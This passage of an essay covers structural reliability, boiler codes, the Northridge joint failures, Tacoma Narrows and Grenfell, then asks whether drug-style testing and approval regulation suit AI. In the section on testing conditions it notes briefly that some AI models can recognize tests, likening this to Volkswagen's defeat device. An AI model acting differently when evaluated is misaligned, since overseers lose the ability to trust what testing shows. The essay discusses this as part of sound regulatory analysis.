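So the new theory mainly made safety more even, and did not establish how safe buildings should be. In representative cases, β for steel beams ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules, depending on the loads, and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the proposed factors. Committees can also use the mathematics to extend an accepted level of safety to a new material, if they have measured how its strength varies.

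Nowak and Kaszyńska argue in *Target Reliability for New, Existing and Historical Structures* that if nobody has reported problems with a class of structures, the existing code is adequate and may even be conservative, so the lowest reliability index (β) found among those structures can serve as the target for calibration. This is reasonable for floors, which millions of people load every day. If 1,000 independent buildings stand for 50 years without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the risk of failure over that period, which corresponds to a β of 2.75.

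The same reasoning is much weaker for earthquakes. A thousand buildings in a city that has had no major earthquake have not been tested against one, and when one comes it shakes them all on the same day. Engineers thought well of welded steel frames until the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles exposed weaknesses in them.

### Why the probabilities are notional

The National Bureau of Standards study calls probabilities such as the table's 1 in 25 "notional" and advises using them, at best, to compare designs. The figure does not mean that engineers expect earthquakes to bring down one building in 25.

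One reason is that failures happen in the tails of the distributions, when an unusually weak member meets an unusually heavy load, and there are few measurements of either. The study calculated a β of 7.4 for a typical brick wall built under inspection, which converts to a failure probability of about 1 in 15 trillion. No set of wall tests could support that number, and a bricklayer's mistake is far more likely. But β is still useful for comparing walls. Without inspection, β for the same wall fell to 4.7, because uninspected walls are weaker on average and more variable.

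The calculation also usually concerns a single member reaching its limit, and the rest of the building may well stay standing if one beam fails.

Reliability targets mostly leave out human error. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of researchers, recommends a reliability index (β) of 4.2 for most ordinary buildings, measured over one year, or a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. According to JCSS's *Target Reliability*, these targets apply to structures as designed, not as built, and exclude failures from human error or ignorance. They assume that inspection and supervision prevent gross errors.

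Surveys of real collapses are patchy, but they have put the rate for engineered buildings at very roughly 1 in 10,000 over a building's lifetime, well below the 1 in 740 implied by a β of 3. Investigators trace most collapses to mistakes in design, construction or use, which the calculation omits. The calculated figure therefore seems to overstate how often a correctly built member fails under an extreme load.

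### Ductility and redundancy

A safety margin may prove too small, so codes also try to control how a structure fails. A ductile member bends or stretches a long way before it breaks, while a brittle one breaks suddenly. In a concrete beam with a moderate amount of steel reinforcement, the steel stretches first, so the beam sags and cracks visibly while still carrying its load. With too much steel, the concrete crushes first and the beam may fail without warning. Codes therefore limit the steel in a beam or require a larger safety margin, even though extra steel would make the beam stronger.

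A sagging ceiling is a warning whatever the cause. Somebody may have stored too much paper upstairs, the concrete may have been poor, or the engineer may have made an arithmetic mistake. In each case, people may have time to leave or prop the ceiling up.

Ductility also lets engineers design a structure without knowing the actual forces inside it. For example, the forces along a steel beam built into a wall at each end depend on how firmly the walls grip it and whether one has settled by a few millimetres. The designer can't know these forces, but in the mid-twentieth century engineers proved a theorem showing that not knowing them doesn't matter for strength if the beam is ductile enough and doesn't buckle. The designer only needs to find one pattern of internal forces that balances the loads without exceeding the material's strength anywhere. If the real pattern is different, the most heavily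 stressed part will stretch and pass some of its load to other parts before the beam collapses. Heyman used the same theorem to explain why the old proportions for masonry worked.

Redundancy means that a load has more than one path to the ground. If one beam in a floor fails, its neighbours can hold up the slab. A bridge hung from a single steel bar falls when the bar breaks. Nowak and Kaszyńska recommend a β of 3.5 over 50 years for main members that share their load with others and 4.0 for those that don't. The higher value cuts the notional probability of failure from about 1 in 4,300 to about 1 in 32,000. They add 0.5 for columns, whose failure can bring down the floors above, and for shear in concrete, which is brittle. In their figures, a strip of concrete slab considered alone often has a β of only 2 to 2.6, which is acceptable because the strips on either side help to carry its load.

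These adjustments rest largely on judgement. The 1980 study describes an earlier proposal for steel buildings that set the target probability of failure for connections about 300 times lower than for the members they join, because a failed connection can be disastrous and a stronger one costs little. The study calls the figure arbitrary. Ductility and redundancy also help only if the structure actually has them. The theorem no longer applies if the parts that are supposed to stretch turn out to be brittle, as many welded joints did at Northridge.

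### The American boiler code

Written rules also made steam boilers, a dangerous technology, acceptable. Nineteenth-century American factories ran on steam, and boilers often exploded. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reported an insurer's count of 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The manual *Steam* lists 198 explosions for 1887 and adds that many more doubtless went unrecorded. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives a slightly lower figure for 1880 but counts more than 2,000 explosions over the following decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so roughly 1 in 500 exploded each year.

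On 10 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. Massachusetts soon adopted a short set of boiler rules, and other states began writing their own. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee to draft a common code, with members from boiler making, steel making, insurance and universities. Some manufacturers objected to limits on steam pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. The first edition of the code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was a single book of 114 small pages.

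The code's central formula for the shell of a boiler is simple statics:

maximum pressure = (strength of the steel × thickness × strength of the seam relative to the plate) / (radius × factor of safety)

For new boilers the factor of safety was 5, meaning the permitted pressure was one fifth of the calculated bursting pressure. Take a boiler with a radius of 30 inches and a half-inch shell, made of steel with a tensile strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, whose seam is 80 per cent as strong as the plate. It should burst at about 733 pounds per square inch, so the permitted pressure is about 147.

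The formula could not predict how a boiler would age. In a lap seam, the maker overlaps the edges of a plate and rivets them, so the shell is not quite round at the joint. Steam pressure pushes the shell towards a true circle, and years of heating and cooling bend the metal back and forth until it cracks where the overlap hides the damage. Farm Collector, a magazine for owners of old machinery, warns that hammer tests don't reveal these cracks and gives their slow growth as the reason for a prohibition in the code. The code required makers of larger boilers to butt the edges together and cover them with straps, which keeps the shell round, and a boilermaker could follow that rule without understanding metal fatigue.

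Enforcement of the ASME boiler code took longer. Each state with a boiler law wanted its own stamp on a boiler, and Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, quotes an official who had seen a boiler with 22 stamps. In 1919 state inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the code uniformly. All but one of the 50 states eventually adopted parts of the code.

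Boilers are far safer now. Around 2000, accidents with boilers and other pressure vessels killed perhaps 10 to 20 people in a typical year, compared with the 259 killed by boilers in the United States alone in 1880. Deaths are a better guide than incident counts, which include failures far less serious than explosions. The National Board counted 2,087 such incidents in North America in 1996.

*Pressure vessel safety*, an article in the review of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, credits codes and standards for this reliability. They surely contributed, but much else changed. Steel had already begun to replace wrought iron in boilers before 1900, and from the 1930s makers could weld the drums and X-ray the welds. Factories were also switching from their own steam engines to electricity, which left fewer boilers near many workers. Because boilers last for decades, a code that mainly governed new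 ones could not have produced a sudden fall in explosions.

Insurers had been inspecting boilers since the 1860s. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, reports that inspectors discovered 178,992 defects in 1915, of which 22,077 were dangerous. Most were faults such as scale, corrosion and leaking tubes, many of which develop in use however well the boiler is designed. Inspections cost about half of what insurers collected in premiums, and Fitch says that insurers who spent too little on them risked paying out more for explosions. Fitch also observed that locomotive boilers were exploding less often after federal officials began to control their design and inspection. That is evidence for rules backed by inspectors, but the federal rules were separate from ASME's.

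The best measurement of a boiler law's effect comes from steamboats. In 1852 Congress required tests of their boilers and licences for their engineers. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated the law's effect from records of explosions, deaths and traffic on the western rivers. The law reduced explosions dramatically at first, but boilers had already been getting steadily safer for each mile a person travelled. If factory boilers followed a similar course, the 1914 code sped up an improvement that insurers and boilermakers had already begun.

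## Where building codes fail

If a building code contains a mistake, engineers who follow the code repeat it in every building they design. A code also offers much less protection when a designer plans something unlike the structures its rules were based on, or when a company finds a way around the rules.

### A weak joint in the code

A steel moment frame has beams joined rigidly to its columns, so it can resist wind and earthquakes without diagonal braces. Engineers expect a strong earthquake to bend the beams permanently near their ends, which absorbs the energy of the shaking. Because engineers counted on this ductility, American codes let them design the frames with only a fraction of the strength needed to avoid permanent bending.

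By the mid-1970s, builders in California had a standard way of joining a steel beam to a column. They welded the beam's top and bottom flanges, the wide plates that carry most of the bending, to the column, and bolted the thin vertical web between the flanges to a small plate. The Uniform Building Code, a model for local codes in the western United States, prescribed this connection for earthquake zones from 1985 to 1994 (Reis and Bonowitz, *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*). Under the 1988 edition, an engineer who preferred another connection had to prove that it worked and design it for forces 25 per cent higher (Hamburger and Malley, *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, 2019). Engineers believed that the standard joint could bend permanently by about one degree without losing much strength.

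The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. In many steel-frame buildings the joints cracked with hardly any bending, usually at the weld between the beam's bottom flange and the column, and some cracks continued through the column. Ceilings and fireproofing hid most of the damage. An engineer inspecting Santa Clarita's city hall discovered the damage when he opened a ceiling and a broken bolt fell on his head. The SAC Joint Venture's *Lessons from Inspection, Evaluation, Repair and Construction of Welded Steel Moment Frames* reports interviews with engineers, inspectors and contractors. None of the engineers had expected the joints to snap, and of the thousands of joints surveyed, only two or three had bent significantly.

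The joint had several faults that made one another worse. The stress was highest at the weld, which was also the weakest part. To weld the bottom flange, a welder often sat on top of the beam and had to stop and start each pass at the web, which left flaws in the middle of the joint. A steel strip behind the weld hid those flaws from inspectors. The most common welding wire was fast and cheap, but its specification did not require it to resist cracking. Many beams were nearly 40 per cent stronger than the specified minimum, which also did harm because they put more force on the weld before they began to bend.

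Researchers had been breaking these joints in laboratories for 25 years. In tests published in 1972, four of the five specimens with bolted webs fractured abruptly, though only after bending a good deal, and the researchers praised the joint's ductility. In 1985 a team tested eight half-size joints for a 47-storey tower in San Francisco. Six broke in a brittle way, yet the team concluded that the tests had verified the design. Engelhardt and Husain then tested eight joints, hoping each would reach a permanent bend of 0.015 radians, a little under one degree. Only one did. Their article, which called for a careful review of the design, appeared a month before the earthquake. Egor Popov, who had led much of the earlier testing, later said his flaw was that he "wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

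Researchers usually blamed the fractures on poor workmanship, and the interviews showed that engineers tended to forget poor results. By the 1980s designers were also using larger beams than laboratories had tested, because they could save money by making fewer rigid joints with larger members. No test before Northridge used a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot, but many of the joints that broke in the earthquake had beams 30 or 36 inches deep, weighing up to 300 pounds per foot. Researchers later compared 91 test specimens and found that deeper beams bent less before they failed.

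Past earthquakes had given engineers false confidence too. Steel buildings generally did better than concrete and masonry ones, but very few had modern welded frames, and hardly anyone opened up the joints to check for damage. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco, engineers thought the welded frames had performed well. Inspectors eventually examined about 30 of them, mostly after Northridge, and found broken joints in five.

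No welded steel frame collapsed at Northridge, and nobody died because of the broken joints. Inspectors examined 155 of these buildings reasonably thoroughly. They found no broken joints in 65, and more than half of the inspected joints were damaged in only three. A joint with a broken bottom flange could still carry some load through its top flange and the bolts in the web. It also helped that the earthquake lasted only 10 to 20 seconds, according to FEMA's *Building Code Lessons From the 1994 Northridge Earthquake*, and that few of the buildings stood where the shaking was strongest. Reis and Bonowitz consider the worst-damaged buildings to have been vulnerable to another earthquake, so the absence of collapses is not good evidence that the joint was safe enough.

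### One flaw in many buildings

The flaw was especially dangerous because so many buildings shared it. Builders had made tens of thousands of these joints in California's building boom of the early 1980s alone. Engineers call it common-cause failure when many units fail together because of one shared flaw.

If 1,000 buildings each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing in a particular earthquake, and those chances are independent, on average one will collapse and more than five almost never will. If the buildings instead all rely on one type of joint, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatally flawed, almost certainly none will collapse, but there is a small chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number of collapses and each building's reliability index are the same in both cases, so a code committee can't use the index to judge the risk of losing a whole city's offices at once.

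Shared flaws also weaken redundancy. If a floor falls only when both of its joints fail, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the floor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling. If both joints fail for the same reason, that chance is closer to 1 in 100.

The damage at Northridge varied more than these examples suggest, because weld quality and the strength of the shaking differed from place to place. Even twin buildings that shook alike had quite different damage.

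Fixing the code took six years. In September 1994 the organization that published the Uniform Building Code withdrew the standard connection and required designers to support any replacement with tests. FEMA, the US emergency-management agency, said engineers had little idea how safe the existing buildings were, and it paid for most of a $12 million research programme run by the SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of engineering bodies and universities. The programme included more than 120 full-scale tests, in which researchers bent a beam and column back and forth until the joint failed.

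In one of the resulting designs, the fabricator deliberately weakens the beam by trimming its flanges a short distance from the column, so that the beam bends there, which protects the weld. SAC published its final guidelines in 2000. An American standard now lists approved connections and limits each one to the range of beam and column sizes that tests support, which addresses the mistake of applying results from small beams to large ones.

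A design can still rest on only a few tests. After Northridge, designers had to provide two or three successful tests that matched their building. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, three successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent, because a joint that fails that often would still pass all three tests about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Reis and Bonowitz criticize the requirement for ignoring reliability, as engineers had before the earthquake. A few successes are much more convincing when researchers can also explain why the old joints broke and why the new ones should bend.

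### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

Bridge designers of the 1930s also extrapolated too far from past successes. American suspension bridges were becoming more slender, and the Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940, took the trend to an extreme. Its main span was 2,800 feet, but its deck was 39 feet wide. The girders that stiffened the deck were 8 feet deep, or 1/350 of the span. On the Golden Gate bridge, finished three years earlier, the equivalent fraction was 1/168.

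The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge moved in the wind from the start. The designers had used solid girders, which blocked the wind, instead of the usual open trusses. The Engineer's *This week in 1941* recounts that people did not think the motion threatened the structure. On 7 November 1940, in a wind of 42 miles an hour, the deck twisted violently and fell into the water.

The designers had treated wind as a steady sideways push, which the bridge could have resisted in a much stronger gale. But a moving deck changes the flow of air around it, and in some conditions the air then pushes in time with the motion and adds energy in every cycle. This effect had usually been too small to matter on heavier and stiffer decks, so designers could ignore it. A larger factor of safety against steady wind would not have revealed the problem, and neither would a reliability index, which covers only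 the kinds of failure someone has thought to include.

The experts who investigated the collapse did not fully understand it either. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, a federal board blamed the random action of turbulent wind. Later researchers showed that the deck's own motion had sustained the forces on it. Bridge engineers began testing models in wind tunnels without waiting for a complete theory, and the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep.

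Engineers had known more about this danger in the nineteenth century, when John Roebling studied suspension bridges that the wind had destroyed and added diagonal cables to his own to restrain movement. The engineer Henry Petroski writes in American Scientist (2004) that later designers considered those cables redundant.

### Do bridges fail every 30 years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, A. C. Walker, argued that Tacoma Narrows was part of a pattern. They pointed to bridge collapses roughly 30 years apart, at the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in 1940. Two steel box-girder bridges, at Milford Haven in Wales and in Melbourne, then collapsed during construction in 1970.

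In Sibly and Walker's account, the designers provided the strength that accepted methods required, but their bridges introduced a new kind of behaviour without anyone realizing it. After years of success, engineers had forgotten what their methods assumed and where those methods stopped being valid. Sibly and Walker suggested that the 30-year interval between failures might reflect poor communication between generations of engineers, but admitted it might be a coincidence.

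The pattern has not predicted the timing of failures well. In the early 1990s Petroski used it to predict a major failure around 2000, probably of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. None had collapsed by 2004. Petroski then proposed that two new footbridges, in Paris and London, fulfilled the prediction. Both swayed sideways when crowds crossed them, and people made the swaying worse by falling into step to keep their balance. The designers had ignored sideways forces from walking, so the footbridges fit Sibly and Walker's explanation. But neither collapsed, and counting them as failures after the fact makes the prediction much easier to satisfy.

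Discover suggests that the bridge collapse expected around 2000 may have come in Minneapolis in 2007. Federal investigators traced that collapse to undersized steel plates in the 40-year-old bridge, a simple design mistake rather than the result of pushing a successful type of bridge beyond its limits.

The original cases are a small and selective sample. D. W. Smith's 1976 survey covered 143 bridge failures since 1847, and anyone who picks a handful from so many can find a regular interval. The Tay bridge, one of the original cases, is also a doubtful fit, because none of its spans was longer than those engineers had already built. Sibly and Walker's explanation is more useful than their date, because engineers can use it to ask which effects a method leaves out and whether a new design is large or slender enough for those effects to matter.

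### Loads that nobody has measured

The Tay bridge fell in a gale, with a train on it. Its engineer, Thomas Bouch, had assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what it may have been that night. Modern code committees have weather records, but these are short. Fifty years of measurements have only a 5 per cent chance of including a load that occurs once in 1,000 years on average.

Committees therefore fit a curve to the highest load measured in each year and extend it beyond the data. A common choice gives the load x that has a 1 in T chance of being exceeded in any year as

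x = μ + (σ / ξ) × (e^(ξy) − 1), where y = −ln(−ln(1 − 1/T))

μ sets the general level of the loads, σ sets their spread, and ξ sets how quickly very large loads become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula is x = μ + σy. The table shows three curves for an invented snow load, chosen so that all three give the same load for an ordinary winter and the same 1-in-50 load, which a code might use.

| Assumed tail | 1 in 2 load | 1 in 50 load | 1 in 1,000 load | 1 in 10,000 load |
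|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (ξ = −0.2) | 50 | 100 | 122 | 132 |
| Medium (ξ = 0) | 50 | 100 | 143 | 175 |
| Heavy (ξ = 0.2) | 50 | 100 | 181 | 287 |

At the 1 in 10 load, the curves with bounded and heavy tails differ from the medium one by only about 6 per cent, so 50 winters of data often cannot show which is right. But the choice greatly affects safety. If a designer multiplies the 1 in 50 load by 1.6, the chance that the load in any year will exceed the result is zero with the bounded tail, about 1 in 3,400 with the medium tail and about 1 in 530 with the heavy tail.

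Committees reduce this uncertainty by pooling records from many weather stations and by simulating thousands of years of hurricanes. For earthquakes, geologists dig trenches across faults and date ruptures that happened before there were instruments. Since 2010 the American standard has mapped wind speeds that have about a 1 in 700 chance of being exceeded each year for ordinary buildings, and rarer speeds for hospitals. This makes the extrapolation explicit, but the committee still has to assume how quickly the probability falls at extreme speeds, and decide how much to rely on past weather as the climate warms.

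Earthquake shaking can still exceed anything on record. One instrument at Northridge measured 1.82 times the acceleration of gravity, which FEMA describes as the highest reading ever in a North American urban area. Popov had warned in 1987 that earthquake forces were too uncertain for engineers to rely entirely on the code's minimum requirements.

### Mistakes that the calculations leave out

In 1976 the Zurich researchers Matousek and Schneider analysed about 800 cases of structural damage and attributed roughly three-quarters to human error. They judged that the next person to handle the work could have caught about a third of the errors with ordinary care, and that extra checks could have caught about half.

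The proportion depends on what counts as an error. Smith attributed 70 of the 143 bridge failures to floods and shifting foundations, and only 5 to inadequate design of the finished bridge. When a river washes away the ground under a pier, one investigator may blame the flood and another the engineer who made the foundations too shallow.

Better calculation does little to prevent collapses caused by mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 building in 100 contains a serious error that gives it a 1 in 10 chance of collapse, while a correctly built one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The average risk is then about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the errors. Making the correct buildings ten times safer would lower the average by only 8 per cent, whereas halving the number of buildings with errors would lower it by 45 per cent.

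Joachim Scheer reached a similar conclusion from studying collapsed bridges. He found that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any recent failures (quoted in *Failed Bridges*, The Happy Pontist's 2010 review of his book). He blames possibilities nobody considered and decisions that look rash in hindsight.

In 1907, the Quebec Bridge, which would have been the longest cantilever bridge in the world, collapsed during construction with 86 workers on it, and 11 survived. The consulting engineer had supervised construction without visiting the site. The chief designer did visit, but had no field experience and could not interpret the warning signs.

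Checks help only if people carry them out. After the Northridge earthquake, testing staff found columns that earlier inspectors had marked "OK" in chalk, although nobody had removed the fireproofing to look at the joints.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The concrete structure could withstand fire, but in a recent refurbishment contractors had covered it with combustible insulation and with aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The refurbished walls violated an existing legal requirement that outside walls adequately resist the spread of fire.

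The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concludes that "systematic dishonesty" by the makers of the panels and insulation was one very significant reason for the choice of materials. Arconic made the panels, which builders could rivet flat to a frame or fold into trays called cassettes. From 2005 Arconic had test data showing that the cassettes reacted very dangerously to fire. It kept telling customers that the product had a good European fire rating, although only the riveted version had received that rating. Arconic has denied misleading anyone.

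The insulation makers exploited a large-scale fire test, BS 8414. Technicians build a section of the complete wall and set a fire against it, and the result applies only to that combination of materials. In 2014 Celotex passed the test with a wall that contained fire-resistant boards in critical positions. The test report did not mention the boards, and Celotex advertised its insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres high. Kingspan relied for years on a single test from 2005, even though it changed the product in 2006 and walls containing the new version did very badly in tests in 2007 and 2008.

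Several organizations should have caught this. The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatized in 1997, ran the Celotex test, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that it was complicit in the misleading report. Its staff also advised its customers, the manufacturers, on how to satisfy the test criteria. Two certification bodies issued certificates with false statements about the products, in some cases using wording from Kingspan's marketing. The national body responsible for supervising the certifiers did not do so properly.

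The official guidance was also flawed because it accepted a rating called Class 0, which came from small-scale tests that could not show how a whole wall would burn. Kingspan claimed the rating for its insulation based on a test of the foil facing alone. In 1999 a parliamentary committee recommended that the large-scale test replace the old standard. In 2001 panels with polyethylene cores burned violently in a government-commissioned test, but the department responsible neither published the result nor warned builders. Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after the Grenfell fire.

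The government has since banned panels with these cores from the outside walls of buildings of any height, and most combustible materials from the outside walls of buildings over 18 metres. These bans rule out some walls that might pass an honestly run large-scale test, but they give manufacturers fewer ways to get a dangerous wall approved.

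## What the three regimes assume about the things they govern

Doctors prescribe drugs that nobody can explain, and some people conclude that AI doesn't need explaining either. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on medical AI, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's version of the comparison, that "we already accept black boxes in medicine". A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't follow.

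Set out in full, the argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Society accepts some drugs that nobody can explain.
2. It is right to accept them, because tests show that they work and are safe enough.
3. Researchers can test AI too.
4. So society can accept AI that passes its tests, even if nobody can explain it.

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known version of this argument in a 2019 paper on black-box medical decisions. He was answering critics who wanted doctors to use simpler, less accurate models because people could interpret them. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, but doctors often lack that kind of causal knowledge. Lithium has stabilized patients' moods for half a century, but how it does so is still uncertain. Theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer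 because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) calls London's case a consistency argument, because London argues that regulators should judge AI by the same evidence as other medical interventions.

London's conclusion is narrower than Topol's remark might suggest. The paper concerns tools that do one job, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. London wants regulators to restrict each tool to tasks on which researchers have shown it to be accurate, and wants hospitals to keep checking it in use. One neural network, for example, correctly ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, so it would have been dangerous to use the ranking to decide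 who could go home. London's restriction is very hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because users choose its tasks.

Researchers can test AI, and *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 8,532 registered trials involving AI in medicine. But to conclude that testing is enough for AI, we also need to show that AI meets the conditions under which testing was enough for drugs. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), Ratti and Zuchowski identify three properties that London finds in both fields: reliance on associations, lack of theory, and opacity. They point out that these properties don't entail that trials will work. Long experience showed that trials manage the risks of drugs, and Ratti and Zuchowski treat medicine as a source of ideas for testing AI rather than as proof that the tests will succeed. Drugs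 need trials because theory is missing, but the trials work for other reasons, such as every patient's tablets containing the same molecule.

### Seven conditions

The regimes assume that a product stays the same after testing. Modafinil tablets sold today contain the molecule that researchers tested, so the old results still apply. Buildings differ from one another, so codes standardize their materials and joints. Kingspan violated this assumption when it changed its insulation and kept relying on a test of the old version. Stier (2026) makes a similar objection to medical AI in *Lost in digitalization*, arguing that a drug's mechanism is constant, while an adaptive system keeps changing its algorithm after approval. Developers can lock a system to prevent this, but Stier warns that even a locked system may draw on new kinds of data.

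Tests also have to resemble the conditions of use. Patients in a drug trial have much the same biology as later patients, although benoxaprofen showed that trial results can fail to carry over when the later patients are older. Grote thinks AI results carry over less well. One tool for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because the lighting was poor. Some models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays relied on text markers or the position of patients' shoulders. A model can therefore pass a test for the wrong reason, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that results on a finite set of tests don't establish what mechanism produced them.

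Adverse-event reporting depends on somebody recognizing a harm and connecting it with the product. Doctors can detect liver damage with blood tests, and drug developers know to look for it. Rofecoxib was a hard case because the heart attacks it caused looked like any others. A tumour missed by an AI tool may be harder still, because the patient goes home reassured and may not fall ill for years.

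All three regimes depend on failures being small and separate enough to learn from. The failures of the RotaShield vaccine were small and separate, so officials could act on a few reports and later manufacturers could test for the same harm. Learning from the failure of welded joints in the Northridge earthquake was much riskier, because the earthquake tested thousands of them at once.

People need time to respond to signs of danger. Patients can stop taking most drugs as soon as a regulator issues a warning, and a ductile beam sags before it breaks. Thalidomide allowed much less time, because its harm to babies became obvious only at birth. Existing buildings are difficult too, because changing the code doesn't repair them.

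The regimes assume that a product doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. This is true of a drug molecule, which has no way to detect that it is being used in a trial. But Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Some AI models can also recognize tests.

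Finally, someone must be able to observe what manufacturers and builders do and forbid it. The FDA can keep a new drug off the market, and a building inspector can stop work on a site. Dietary supplements are a hard case because Americans take them for their health, but manufacturers can sell them without first proving to the FDA that they work.

The three regimes rely on these conditions to different degrees:

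| Condition | Randomized trials | Adverse-event reporting | Building codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | Yes | Yes, or analysts can't combine reports | For materials and parts, not whole buildings |
| Tests resemble use | Yes | No, because reports come from use | Yes |
| People can recognize and attribute harms | They must recognize them; the control group helps with attribution | Yes, both | Yes, to correct the code |
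| Failures are small and separate | Yes | Yes | Yes, to learn from past buildings |
| There is time to respond | Mainly for stopping a harmful trial | Yes | Partly; ductility can provide it |
| Testing doesn't change behaviour | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |
| Someone can observe and forbid | Yes, when trials decide approval | Yes, to act on a signal | Yes |

Adverse-event reporting can make up for unrealistic tests because it tracks a product in ordinary use. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends it as a model for monitoring AI capabilities for this reason. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found plans for monitoring after deployment for only 9 per cent of the AI health tools registered with the FDA.

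### Approval regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether a regulator could govern the most advanced AI models as the FDA governs drugs. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether a company may proceed. These two powers reinforce each other, because a company that needs permission has reason to test more than it otherwise would and to follow the regulator's methods. A company with other drugs in development also has reason to protect its reputation with the regulator.

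Carpenter and Ezell describe six conditions that help drug regulation work. The regulator can identify the product, usually a molecule, and the companies responsible for it. Scientists have methods for measuring its risks. The regulator can see whether a company has carried out the required tests, and companies find it hard to develop and sell a drug in secret. The industry is small enough to supervise, with help from doctors, insurers and the courts.

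They find AI a weak fit on several of these points. Other companies can train a model further or connect it to new software, and either change can alter its risks. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new product, and whether evidence about one version applies to another. The companies that modify a model may also lack the access and expertise to test it as thoroughly as its original developer could. A model can also be dangerous before release, because someone might steal it and use it, whereas a failed drug can sit harmlessly on a shelf. A regulator might therefore need to approve some kinds of development too.

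Measuring the risks is harder still. The economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. With AI, Carpenter and Ezell add, people may not even be able to complete the list. They compare attacking a model to find its weaknesses with running financial stress tests. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter notes in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that medicine took a century or more before researchers knew most of a drug's possible harms and could estimate their probabilities.

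Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers faced nothing like that scrutiny when Carpenter and Ezell were writing. Regulators might detect the training of large models from the computing power it uses, but cheaper training would make this harder, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules.

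Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this amounts to "an impossibility result", because the conditions could develop for AI as they did for drugs. The American drug law of 1906 let officials remove products from sale but gave them no veto over new drugs, and approval became more demanding as pharmacology and statistics improved. They think the greatest obstacles for AI are enforcement and, perhaps above all, the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. They concede that gradual learning may fail if the worst harms come early. This seriously limits the comparison, because American drug law developed partly through disasters from which the country could recover.

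### Products whose effects spread

Carpenter and Ezell also worry that harm from AI could spread across borders. Medicine has some experience with products that affect people who never used them. Oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which vaccinated children can pass to others. This can protect people who never received a dose, but where too few children are immune, the virus can circulate long enough to mutate and regain the ability to cause paralysis.

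Health Policy Watch's *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* reports 151 cases of type 2 vaccine-derived polio in 13 countries by late October 2025, down from 182 in 16 countries a year earlier. The natural virus caused only 38 cases between January and October 2025, according to the Associated Press (2026).

A conventional trial is badly suited to detecting this harm. Comparing treated and untreated people works only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. If the vaccine virus spreads to the control group, both groups may suffer, and the difference between them will understate the harm. The outbreak may also begin years later and somewhere else, and its likelihood depends on the surrounding population as well as the vaccine. GPEI's *Variant Poliovirus Outbreaks and the Type 2 Novel Oral Polio Vaccine (nOPV2)* (2025) attributes the outbreaks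 partly to poor vaccination coverage and partly to countries removing the type 2 virus from the routine oral vaccine in 2016, after which young children's gut immunity to it declined.

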